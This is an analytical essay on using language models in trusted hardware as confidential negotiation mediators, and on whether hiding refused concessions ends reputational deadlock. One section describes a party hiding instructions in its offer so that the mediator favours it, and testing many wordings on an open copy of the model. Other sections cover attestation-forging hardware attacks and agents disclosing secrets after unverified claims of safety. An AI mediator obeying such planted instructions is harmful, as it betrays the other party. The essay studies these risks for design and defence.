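Cryptographic protocols suit questions that the parties can write as a formula, such as whether a bid is at least as high as a demand, but many deals also depend on terms expressed in words. Suppose the seller of the used machine would take 80 for the machine alone or 90 with a year's warranty, and the buyer would pay 75 without a warranty or 100 with one. They can't agree on a price for the machine alone, but any price from 90 to 100 with the warranty would suit both. A circuit could include the warranty if both sides had thought of it beforehand, but it couldn't handle a seller's message saying that it might pay for repairs if the buyer's staff do the routine maintenance.

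A language model can read such an offer and look for terms that suit both sides. But it normally processes text in readable form, so whoever runs the model can see both sides' secrets. Running the model under encryption would prevent this, but Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the time at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Even at 100 seconds per token, a 300-token proposal would take more than eight hours.

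The faster alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model in a protected environment could act as a trusted third party. The parties would agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what each may enter and what the model may answer. In Yao's millionaires' problem, for example, each millionaire would enter their wealth as a whole number, and the model could answer only "first" or "second" to indicate who is richer.

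Cryptography already solves that problem with a proof, so Shumailov and colleagues recommend using a model mainly for large tasks without a fixed structure. They concede that a model's guarantees are weaker. Nobody can prove that a model has correctly carried out a request in ordinary language, because the request doesn't correspond to an exact mathematical function.

### From attestation to deletion

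A negotiation through a model in protected hardware would go through these steps:

1. Both sides examine and approve the program, including the model and its instructions.
2. Each side asks the hardware for an attestation, which is signed evidence of which program is running inside it. The processor computes a hash of the program, the kind of short code used in sealed commitments, and signs it together with a random number that the side has just chosen. That side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation.
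3. Each side encrypts its position with a key that only the program can unlock, and sends it. The attestation should cover this key too. Otherwise the operator could pass on a genuine attestation but substitute its own key and read the positions.
4. The model reads both positions and looks for terms that both sides would accept.
5. The program sends both sides the agreement, or "no deal".
6. The program deletes the positions and the model's working notes.

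According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Intel's system relies on a central key that Intel manages, while each AMD processor signs with its own key. In both cases the parties check the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the manufacturer. So they still have to trust a third party, although a chip maker is unlikely to have a stake in the price of a used machine.

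Attestation also identifies a program without showing how it will behave. A programmer can check a program that compares two prices by reading its code, but nobody can check a language model by reading its billions of parameters. The parties need a copy of the model even to check its hash, so Shumailov and colleagues expect full attestation to be practical only with openly available models and software.

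Speed is less of a problem. *Conditional Recall* cites a 2024 benchmark in which the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips slowed them by no more than 7%. Duddu and He report that the major cloud companies offer such hardware.

A model running in protected memory can still put a secret in its answer. Duddu and He therefore trained a model to resist requests designed to extract sensitive text, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer containing it. The model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. They require only that sensitive information not appear in the output, which is weaker than the cryptographic standard that a party should learn nothing beyond the result. For example, if a mediator reports that the parties disagree about the price but not the warranty, it discloses neither party's price limit, but the buyer learns that the seller would give a warranty.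 Restricting the mediator's output to a complete agreement or "no deal" prevents this.

Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCrypt*, argue that ordinary software outside the language model should enforce secrecy, because nobody can guarantee how the model will respond. Their software encrypts each answer so that only people entitled to see all the data used to produce it can read it. For example, Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but which one she receives would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The software therefore encrypts the answer so she can't read it.

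In tests, the agents chose the right data and calculation more than 85% of the time, and they leaked nothing even when they chose wrongly. In a negotiation, the model could likewise draft the terms, and a simple program would release them only if the price was within both parties' limits. A mistake by the model could then lose a deal but could not commit a party to a price beyond its limit.

### NDAI agreements

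*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies an inventor who needs an investor, a case in which the secret is the product itself. The name combines NDA, for non-disclosure agreement, with AI.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with a buyer's investment and 20 if the inventor develops it alone. The buyer won't invest without seeing it, but a buyer who has seen it can use it without paying, or demand a lower price. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The inventor therefore keeps the invention secret and gets 20, the buyer gets nothing, and they lose a gain of 80 between them. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement lets the inventor sue, but the inventor first has to discover the misuse and prove it.

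In Stephenson and colleagues' design, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent the whole invention, and they bargain over the price. If both accept, a program on a blockchain releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller in a single transaction. If either agent leaves or time runs out, the environment deletes the session. In the model, the agents split the gain of 80 equally, so the buyer pays 60 and gains 40, and the seller gets 60 instead of 20.

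An inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the invention has certain properties, but the buyer might not know which properties to ask about. In the paper's example, a buyer gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, expects a forklift, and finds it has bought an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that the Manhattan Project had achieved a chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. An agent inside the protected environment can examine the whole invention, and the buyer learns nothing unless there is a deal.

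To allow for imperfect hardware, Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among environments run by different providers, so that several would have to conspire to recover it. The secret is safe as long as the conspirators expect to lose more in penalties than they would gain. If this protects secrets worth up to 60, the inventor shows only a part of the invention worth 60. The buyer pays 36 for it, and the inventor keeps the rest, worth 8 without investment. The inventor's total is 44, still more than 20. This calculation assumes a fair chance that somebody will notice a breach, because penalties don't deter an attacker who expects to leave no trace.

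The paper's model also allows for agents that make mistakes. If the buyer's agent should offer 60 but offers 55, the seller's agent refuses and the deal is lost. If the buyer's agent offers 70, the seller's agent accepts and the buyer overpays. The buyer can limit overpayment by giving its agent a budget cap. In the paper's example, inventions are worth from 0 to 1 and the agent aims to pay 60% of the value. The buyer's expected gain disappears when the size of the errors reaches 0.4 without a cap, or 0.6 with one.

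The model sets the cap at the invention's value, which the buyer doesn't know in advance. In practice, the buyer would have to set a cap high enough for the best invention it hoped to find, which would give little protection against overpaying for a poor one. The errors in the model are also random, whereas a seller who found a way to mislead the buyer's agent would make it overpay every time.

### Whether agents disclose more when protected

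The NDAI design works only if the seller's agent discloses the invention once it is protected. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, began to doubt that agents would do this after an experiment with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They expected language-model players to form stronger alliances when negotiating pacts in protected sessions, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models couldn't tell whether an environment was safe. A model works the same way inside protected hardware as outside it, and only the text it receives can indicate where it is running.

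They then had ten language models act as an inventor's agent and reply to a buyer's agent that asked for full technical details. They tested each model on ten inventions under four conditions and repeated each combination five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). In the first condition, they told the agent in its prompt that it was not in a trusted execution environment and that messages might leak. In the other three, they told it that it was in one and that a failed negotiation would be deleted. In two of these, the agent also had to request an attestation, which came back valid in one and failed in the other. Nothing ran in protected hardware, and the attestations were simulated.

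| Model | Told "not protected" | Told "protected" | Told "protected", attestation valid | Told "protected", attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
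| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A bare claim of protection, which anyone can write, raised average disclosure from 0.30 to 0.45. Adding a valid attestation barely changed the average because seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less, with GPT-4o disclosing nothing in at least half of its runs. After a failed attestation, all ten disclosed less than they did with no protection. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 disclosed about 60% of the details even after a warning that messages might leak.

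Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. However, the models in the experiment had nothing to verify, because they received only a text reporting that the attestation was valid, which a dishonest operator could also send. A principal's own software could check the attestation's signature before giving the agent any secrets, and then tell the agent what to disclose.

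The study also treats disclosure as a sign that a model believes it is safe. But the prompt told the agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak, so an agent might withhold details for other reasons, such as bargaining tactics. Repeating the experiment in real protected hardware would be difficult, because outsiders couldn't read the replies to score them. The agents' own principals would face the same secrecy, since they receive only the final agreement, or nothing if the talks fail.

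### Agents that can forget

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. *Conditional Recall*, from October 2025, examines what would change if a player could take a pill that erased chosen memories, in view of the other players. No such pill exists, but a trusted execution environment could do the same for an AI agent by deleting its records. The paper extends the idea well beyond selling inventions.

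In one example, a shop sells the same item to the same customer on two days. The customer's limit is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A shop that remembers the customer's first-day choice charges 30 on the first day, then 60 on the second if the customer bought and 30 if not. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if its limit is at least 60. The 40% of customers who do so pay 90 over the two days, and another 30% pay 30 on the second day, so the shop earns 45 per customer on average.

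A shop that forgets charges 50 each day. Half the customers buy both times, so it earns an average of 50 per customer over the two days. Forgetting helps the shop because customers no longer have a reason to hide how much they would pay. But the customers' average gain falls from 32.50 to 25, so the combined gain of the shop and its customers falls slightly.

Forgetting can also end a standoff. A carpet seller asks 10,000 for a rug that is worth 2,000 to him, and the buyer offers 4,000 but would pay 12,000. Both delay because each thinks the other may be too stubborn ever to move. Suppose the buyer takes the pill and keeps forgetting how long they have been bargaining. In the paper's equilibrium, the buyer then never changes its offer, and the seller, who saw it take the pill, accepts 4,000. The seller gains 2,000 and the buyer gains 8,000. The paper covers only the case where the buyer alone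 has the pill. If the seller had one too, he could hold out for 10,000 in the same way, and they would be back in a game of Chicken.

In one example, a gang kills business owners who offer too little, so that later victims will fear it. An owner who forgets alone gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget together and the gang knows it, violence no longer builds a reputation and the gang accepts low payments. In another example, generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate, and then forget what they saw. Software inspectors that could forget this way would help the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, which kept inspectors out to hide a vulnerable site.

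### Untested proposals for mediators

One proposal would use a language model running in protected hardware to mediate between AI laboratories that would each slow down if their rivals did. Each laboratory would send the model an encrypted statement of its progress, the steps it would take, its conditions and the terms it could never accept. A laboratory might offer to pause large training runs if the others did too, but ask for an exception for safety research. The model would check whether the laboratories' definitions of safety research were compatible and suggest a compromise if they weren't. It would then report the minimum conditions for a deal, or report that no deal was possible and delete the statements.

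With three or more laboratories, a failure wouldn't show which one had blocked the deal. The proposal also suggests reporting how close they had come, but a laboratory could exploit this by changing its statement slightly and trying again. A laboratory could also overstate its conditions, as a seller can overstate its limit. The mediator couldn't check whether the laboratories kept to the pause afterwards. The proposal is a conceptual sketch with no experiments.

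*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar arrangement for negotiations in general. Each person would have an AI delegate that reads background documents, asks about their preferences, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs. The delegates would communicate through a neutral AI mediator that receives private information from all of them and searches for deals. A trusted organisation would run the mediator, or for higher stakes the mediator might be cryptographically secure and have public code.

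Forethought acknowledges that parties will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their positions, and aims only to make this rare or unprofitable. It says the security needed for high-stakes use "isn't possible today", and that making a delegate serve its principal's real interests is an unsolved problem. It suggests starting with small matters, such as office temperature. It also warns that secret coordination could help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup. A mediator that kept refused offers secret from outsiders would also hide them from competition authorities.

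### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection that these designs rely on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected environments, lists three physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026, some of which used cheap equipment placed between a processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on one generation of AMD server processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation signing keys. An attacker with that secret could produce a valid signature for an unprotected machine.

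Side-channel attacks can also infer secrets from traces of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. For example, if the agents usually give up within a minute but this time bargain for an hour before failing, an observer could guess that they came close to a deal. Making every session last the same time would prevent this.

Designers often don't claim that their systems withstand such attacks. Duddu and He leave side channels out of scope, and *zk-Agreements* (2025), a protocol for confidential contracts, excludes physical tampering and most side channels. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses physical access by seeking assurance that a protected machine is running in a known data centre, which Stephenson and colleagues also recommend. The parties then have to trust the data centre's staff. This may be enough for the sale of a machine, but a merger or an arms agreement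 would justify a much more expensive attack. At a minimum, neither party should hold the hardware, since each has a reason to attack it.

### Influencing the model

Secure hardware does not prevent one side from manipulating the model it runs. A seller could hide instructions in its offer that tell the mediator to propose the highest price the buyer would accept. Shumailov and colleagues point out that an open model makes this easier. The parties need a copy to check the attestation, but an attacker can use that copy to try thousands of wordings in private and submit the one that works best.

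A model can also favour one side without anyone attacking it, for instance if polished legal prose sways it more than a small firm's plain letter. If AI laboratories used a model that one of them had made, the others would have reason to suspect it of favouring its maker, and an attestation would prove only that the agreed model was running. The parties could run several models and accept only terms that all of them proposed. They could also test the mediator with the two sides' positions swapped. Simple checks outside the model can enforce price limits, but they can't detect a mediator that always proposes 98 when both sides would accept any price from 80 to 100.

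### Deletion that nobody can observe

Deleting a file looks the same whether or not someone copied it first. An attestation can show that the program contains an instruction to erase its records, but the parties have to rely on the hardware to carry out that instruction and to have kept everyone else from copying the records beforehand. Shumailov and colleagues reported in January 2025 that two of Nvidia's leading AI chips had no built-in way to ensure that they retained nothing, so operators had to resort to measures such as switching them off and on again. A broken promise to delete is also hard to detect later, because a buyer who used an inventor's idea a year afterwards could claim to have thought of it independently.

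Running a session again can be as harmful as keeping a copy of it. *Conditional Recall* discusses one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets. Quantum mechanics makes them possible in theory, but practical versions need trusted execution environments. If the parties couldn't start a new copy with the same inputs, a one-time program would limit them to one attempt with Fanning's mediator, who sometimes withholds a deal that both sides have accepted.

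### An informed AI that can't commit to silence

An AI agent that knows its principal's secrets can also cause harm without leaking anything. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives both sides' payoffs.

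| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2.

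Now suppose the defender has an AI that knows how strong the defender is, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for the defender at that moment. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. An attacker who sees no proof can therefore conclude that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −3.5. The AI can't avoid this by promising to stay silent, because it would break the promise whenever the defender was strong. In another example, the AI informs the defender privately. The attacker expects this and changes its strategy, and the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2.

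Mattsson and colleagues constructed these examples to prove that such harm is possible, not to show how common it is. In the machine sale, the seller's agent might be able to prove that the bearings are sound. It would then do so whenever they were, so a buyer who received no proof would assume they were worn.

The harm disappears if the AI can bind itself in advance to reveal nothing. An attested program that can output only an agreement or "no deal" does this, but only if the agent has no other way to reach the other side. If the seller keeps a copy of its agent outside the protected hardware, the copy could send the proof, so the buyer would again treat its silence as a sign that the bearings are worn.

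## Whether secrecy of refused concessions ends reputational deadlock

Suppose the mediator keeps quiet, or the cryptography and the hardware work as intended, and a refused concession really does stay secret. Whether that ends a reputational deadlock depends on why the parties were holding back. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Both sides would rather accept some available deal than continue the conflict.
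2. Each side holds back only because, if the other side refused its concession, people would see this and think it weak.
3. The protocol hides refused concessions.

If all of these are true, each side can concede without risk, and two parties that deadlocked for fear of looking weak no longer have a reason to wait.

An escrow doesn't help unless both parties want a deal, and Gertner and Miller mention litigants who want their day in court instead. Parties who do want a deal may have other reasons to hold back besides fear of a visible refusal. They may worry about what people will think once they have settled, expect to gain by waiting, or hesitate to suggest the protocol at all.

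### Two kinds of reputational loss

A small model separates two losses that the argument treats as one. Let *g* be a party's gain from a deal, *r* what it loses if others see it concede alone, and *s* what it loses if others see that it has settled. The party thinks that the other side will concede with probability *p*. If it does nothing, it gains and loses nothing. Its concession is then worth:

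- p(g − s) − (1 − p)r as an open offer
- p(g − s) under an agreement-only protocol

Suppose *g* is 10, *r* is 30 and *p* is 0.5.

| Loss from having settled (*s*) | Open offer | Protected offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −12 | +3 |
| 12 | −16 | −1 |

The protocol removes *r* but leaves *s* unchanged. When the reputational loss from settling is 4, the protocol gives a party reason to make an offer that would otherwise not be sensible. When the loss is 12, the party would rather continue the conflict even if it knew that the other side would concede.

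The model also shows how two parties can deadlock although each would gain 6 from settling. An open offer is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 83% likely to concede, so a party that puts the chance at 50% stays silent. If the other side reasons the same way, the true chance is zero, so neither side gains by making an open offer. A protected offer is worthwhile at any chance above zero.

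But if there is no chance that the other side will bid seriously, a protected offer is worth no more than silence. Gertner and Miller's model therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody uses the escrow. If preparing a bid costs 1 in lawyers' time, it is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 17% likely to bid seriously. This may partly explain why most offers in Nebraska's escrow apparently met no counter-offer.

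An offer can be worth making even if secrecy is imperfect. If a refused offer has a probability *q* of becoming public, the party that made it loses a further (1 − *p*)*qr* on average. With the first set of figures, the offer is worth 3 − 15*q*, which is positive as long as *q* is below 20%.

### What later opponents see

Because of the loss *s*, Gertner and Miller doubted that escrows would help a defendant who wants a reputation for toughness. An escrow hides the offers that fail, but future claimants care more about the offers that succeed, because those show that suing this defendant is profitable.

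Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement-Bargaining Models*, classify the people who learn from a lawsuit by their distance from it. Immediate parties include the litigants, their lawyers, the court and anyone funding the case. Related parties are people who might sue the same defendant, including those who don't yet know that it harmed them. Distant parties are people involved in unrelated future cases and observers such as journalists and legislators.

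These outsiders can learn something from a settlement even when the amount is confidential. Plaintiffs with smaller damages are more likely to settle, so an outsider who learns only that a case settled will lower its estimate of the plaintiff's damages. In other cases, settling suggests guilt. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Briggs, Huryn and McBride in which the government sues a company for breaking competition law and the company's customers may then sue for three times their losses. In the model, innocent companies never offer to settle with the government. Some guilty ones do, knowing that private lawsuits will follow and that they will have to settle those too. An escrow could hide a guilty company's offer if the government refused it, but it couldn't hide the settlement that brings the private lawsuits.

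One reply is to make the deal itself confidential. In one of Daughety and Reinganum's models, two plaintiffs sue the same defendant in turn, and the later one sues only if she realises that the defendant harmed her. She is most likely to realise this after a trial, less likely after a public settlement, and least likely after a confidential one. Defendants will therefore pay extra for confidentiality, and more of them settle the first case. In the small model, if confidentiality halved *s* from 12 to 6, a protected offer would be worth +2 instead of −1. But fewer cases go to trial, so the public learns less about who caused harm. In related work, Daughety and Reinganum found that firms make their products less safe when they can settle safety lawsuits confidentially.

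Another reply is that outsiders also learn from a continued conflict. A trial usually reveals more than a settlement does, and a bad verdict can encourage the next plaintiff. In a model by Che and Yi, which Daughety and Reinganum also review, one defendant faces a series of plaintiffs, and the verdict in an early case changes the defendant's chances in later ones. A defendant that is likely enough to lose offers more than it otherwise would, to avoid a trial, while one that is likely enough to win offers less, because a victory would help it later. For a defendant with a poor case, *s* can therefore be negative, because settling protects its prospects. The toughness objection applies mainly to defendants who expect to do well in court.

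The protocol may also lower *s* by changing what others can infer from a settlement. Suppose a seller opens at 98 and sells a machine for 90 through an escrow. A later buyer who knows about the escrow knows that the first buyer also conceded. The sale is therefore weaker evidence that pressure works on the seller than an open retreat to 90 would have been. But the later buyer still learns that the seller accepted 90, and may care only about that.

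People can also work out a party's general policy even if every deal is kept secret. In another of Daughety and Reinganum's models, a defendant can settle quietly with the first victim to sue, before others join the case and share its costs. The victims foresee this without seeing any deal, so all who intend to sue do so immediately, in what Daughety and Reinganum call a "gold rush". If the victims all know who harmed them, so many may sue that the defendant would be better off if the law prohibited such early settlements.

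A party's own side may also learn of its concessions. A union negotiator who needs a committee's authority to enter a secret figure has already shown the committee that concession, whatever the employer does, so the protocol can't protect the negotiator from members who think the figure too low. Gertner and Miller see a possible benefit when the representative is prolonging the dispute. A lawyer paid by the hour has an incentive to overstate the strength of a case, but a client who sees the escrow as a special opportunity to settle may decide personally instead of leaving it to the lawyer.

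### Who suggests the protocol

A party that would gain from making a secret concession may still not want to suggest an escrow, because the suggestion can make its case look weak. Gertner and Miller expect escrows to appeal most to litigants with weak cases. Suppose half of all litigants have weak cases, and 60% of those would suggest an escrow, compared with 10% of litigants with strong cases. An opponent who receives the suggestion should then put the chance of a weak case at 86%. Litigants with strong cases will stop suggesting escrows to avoid that impression, after which a suggestion is proof of weakness. If the reputational harm from suggesting an escrow lowers the party's payoff by 5, the payoff from a protected offer in the model falls from +3 to −2, and the parties are deadlocked over the procedure instead of the price.

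Firms could agree to use an escrow when they sign a contract, before either knows who will have the weaker case. Gertner and Miller offer three explanations of why they don't, and find none completely convincing. Firms may worry that proposing an escrow will suggest they expect a dispute, much as proposing a prenuptial agreement can suggest doubts about a marriage. The lawyers who draft the contract may profit from expensive disputes. Or the parties may not know about escrows or understand their advantages. An accident victim can't agree to an escrow in advance, having had no dealings with the defendant before the accident. Agreeing in advance may not help in a house sale either, because a buyer who has found the house may already know what it is worth to them.

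To remedy this, Gertner and Miller would have the court open an escrow in every case by default. If either litigant could withdraw after the dispute began, withdrawing would signal confidence and staying in would again look weak. Gertner and Miller would let parties exclude the escrow in a contract, and a litigant who dislikes it can secretly enter a figure the opponent would never accept.

The same idea could work without a court. An online marketplace could run a secret comparison on every listing, so that taking part would reveal nothing about a particular seller. A mediator between two governments could ask both for their terms on the first day of every month, whether or not anything had changed. But a default only hides a party's interest in settling. Nebraska's experience suggests that it doesn't make the other side enter a serious figure, and it doesn't affect *s*.

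### Parties that gain by seeming immovable

Some parties avoid making concessions because looking stubborn gives them an advantage. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this in 2000. As Jarque and colleagues describe the model, each party has some chance of being a type that will never change its opening demand. Any concession shows that a party isn't that type, so in equilibrium a party that concedes anything has to concede everything.

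In Fanning's example, each party demands 75 out of 100 and has a 25% chance of being inflexible. Without a mediator, flexible parties give in gradually, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent between waiting and giving in. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be inflexible.

| Value of the deal that remains after delay | Chance that a party still holding out is inflexible |
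|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 6.25% | 100% |

A flexible party can therefore build an undeserved reputation for resolve, and some do so until almost all of the deal's value is lost.

An agreement-only protocol would let these parties concede without damaging that reputation, but they may not want to. In the machine sale, the seller gains 10 by selling at 90 but loses 4 for having settled, which leaves 6. Suppose it thinks that if it refuses, there is an even chance that the buyer will later propose 90 openly, leading to a price of 94. The seller then refuses, because refusing is worth 7 on average: it gains 14 half the time and does its reputation no harm.

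A seller's secret acceptance matters only when the buyer has also accepted, and a buyer who has secretly accepted 90 is more likely than most to give way later. Waiting is therefore most attractive in the cases where the protocol would have produced a deal. This is also why Fanning's mediator has to withhold some deals that both sides have accepted.

These parties don't quite fit the definition of reputational deadlock, since they hope for a victory as well as fearing embarrassment. Real negotiators may have both motives, and an observer would find it hard to tell the two motives apart. A firm deadline reduces the hope of victory, because if the talks really end when the protocol reports no deal, the seller has nothing to wait for and does better to accept 90. But talks can usually continue, so the seller may go on waiting.

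### Experiments on saving face

The argument also assumes that a visible concession makes a negotiator look weak and that a third party can prevent this. Psychologists tested both assumptions around 1970.

Podell and Knapp (1969), in *The effect of mediation on the perceived firmness of the opponent*, compared two ways of breaking a deadlock, a concession by the opponent and the same offer from a third party. According to *Social Conflict*, a set of university lecture notes, people often interpreted the opponent's concession as weakness, and were more likely to expect further concessions than when the third party made the offer. In the machine sale, a seller who moves from 98 to 90 would lead the buyer to expect 86, while a mediator who proposed 90 would raise the buyer's hopes less. This supports the claim that *r* is greater than zero, at least in the eyes of the current opponent, but the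 study didn't measure what later opponents would think.

Pruitt and Johnson (1970), in *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, studied the person making the concession. Their 96 undergraduates bargained against a programmed opponent that conceded quickly or slowly, under high or low time pressure. The students made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between the two positions. They also conceded more under high time pressure and against an opponent that had conceded quickly. According to the lecture notes, mediation worked best under high time pressure against a slow opponent, the combination most like a deadlock.

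Pruitt and Johnson also found that the mediator relieved the sense of personal weakness that people otherwise felt when they conceded, especially if they were torn about conceding. This differs from the benefit of an escrow. A negotiator who enters 90 in a sealed bid knows that nobody will see it if it fails but still has to decide to give ground, whereas one who accepts a mediator's 90 can regard the figure as someone else's idea. If pride is part of the reluctance to concede, a procedure in which a neutral party suggests the terms may work better than one that only compares bids.

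Later experiments were less favourable to mediation. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, varied bargainers' need to save face and the type of intervention they expected: a mediator's suggestion, a binding decision, a third party's choice of the better of the two sides' own proposals, or no intervention. Bargainers with a strong need to save face, whom a face-saving procedure ought to help most, were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention.

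Bigoness (1974), in *The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention in Resolving Bargaining*, had pairs of subjects bargain as union and management over a contract with several issues. Eleven pairs with no third party reached a contract, compared with 2 of 20 in the mediation condition, 7 of 20 when the two sides could agree to binding arbitration, and 10 of 20 when arbitration was compulsory. Pairs in the mediation condition exchanged the fewest bids. Arbitration helped pairs settle more issues when the conflict was mild, but pairs in severe conflict did best on their own.

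A likely explanation is that people who expect help save their concessions for it. Bigoness studied how the prospect of intervention affects bargaining, so the results don't show how many of the remaining pairs a mediator could have brought to agreement. But an escrow that opens on a known date could likewise halt open talks until then. That does little harm if the escrow opens early and settles many cases, but it wastes the parties' time if the escrow usually fails.

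These experiments support the idea that who proposes the terms affects how weak a concession looks and feels. They provide less support for secrecy itself, because they varied the third party's role instead of hiding refused concessions. Babcock and Landeo did test a secret escrow and found more settlements, but they followed a model in which a reasonable offer hurts the party making it because of what the opponent infers about the value of the claim. Their result doesn't show how an escrow would affect a party with a reputation to defend against later opponents.

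### Agents that share one policy

AI agents change the size of these losses. A person's concession is evidence mainly about that person, but when a firm uses the same agent with the same instructions in thousands of negotiations, as Walmart does with its suppliers, a concession by one copy is evidence about all the others.

Suppose that each later deal becomes 0.10 less profitable when others see a copy settle, and 0.75 less profitable when they see it concede alone. The gain from the present deal is 10 and the other side has a 50% chance of conceding, as before. The last column gives the chance of exposure above which a protected offer is no longer worthwhile.

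| Later deals | Loss from settling (*s*) | Loss from conceding alone (*r*) | Open offer | Protected offer | Highest tolerable chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7.50 | +0.75 | +4.50 | Any |
| 40 | 4 | 30 | −12 | +3 | 20% |
| 80 | 8 | 60 | −29 | +1 | 3% |
| 120 | 12 | 90 | −46 | −1 | None |

An agent with ten later deals ahead can concede openly, but one with 120 shouldn't settle even if the protocol hides refused concessions, unless the deal itself can also be confidential. Between these extremes, the protocol determines whether the agent should settle. As the number of later deals grows, even a small risk of a leak becomes too great.

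The table may overstate the loss for an agent with a long record. If ten earlier negotiations are public and the agent gave way in five of them, giving way once more raises its concession rate from 50% to about 55%. After 1,000 negotiations at the same rate, one more concession raises it by only 0.05 percentage points. That concession reveals very little because the other side already knows how the agent behaves. The designer's concern is then the agent's overall policy, which is harder to keep secret than any one concession.

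An agreement-only protocol does a poor job of hiding a policy that many agents share. Suppose a hundred copies of a selling agent all demand 80, and each buyer bids only once, so nobody breaks a rule against repeated attempts. Buyers who compare results will find that bids of 79 fail and bids of 81 succeed, so as a group they have still probed the policy repeatedly. If the buyers are themselves copies of one agent, they may share a log and need no agreement to compare results. The seller could give each copy a slightly different demand, but the copies with higher demands would lose some sales that the others would have made.

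Logs can also expose a concession that the protocol keeps secret. Before entering its bid, the seller's agent may write in its working notes that it would accept 80, and the seller's firm or the model's supplier may keep those notes. A court could order their disclosure, or a thief could steal them. If the developer trains the next version of the model on them, that version's behavior may reveal the limit. A seller who deletes the notes avoids these risks but can no longer check how the agent bargained.

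Secrecy can be less necessary when the parties can inspect each other's code. An agent programmed to accept 90 only if the other side does too could show that rule openly, because it proves that the agent will never concede alone and that an opponent gains nothing by waiting. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices work in a similar way. But a principal can also program an agent never to accept less than 95, and prove that too. In Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible party can only pretend to be inflexible, but a programmer can produce an agent that really is. If both sides do this with incompatible demands, no mediator can help them.

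Recent experiments with negotiating agents have tested only parts of this. Liang and Xu, and Erdogan and colleagues, studied agents that had no reputation to lose. Bottazzi and Park's results bear more directly on whether an agent will use the safety a protocol offers. Their models disclosed more after a bare claim of protection but hardly any more after a valid attestation. Agents may therefore concede more when they believe that a failure will stay secret, but they may believe this just because an opponent who is recording everything says so.

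To test this directly, experimenters could have copies of one agent bargain with a series of opponents who can see its record, and separately vary whether the record includes refused offers and whether it includes completed deals. If the model is right, hiding refused offers should increase the number of deals most when the agent expects a moderate number of later opponents. When the agent expects many, hiding refused offers should have little effect unless the experimenters hide the deals too.
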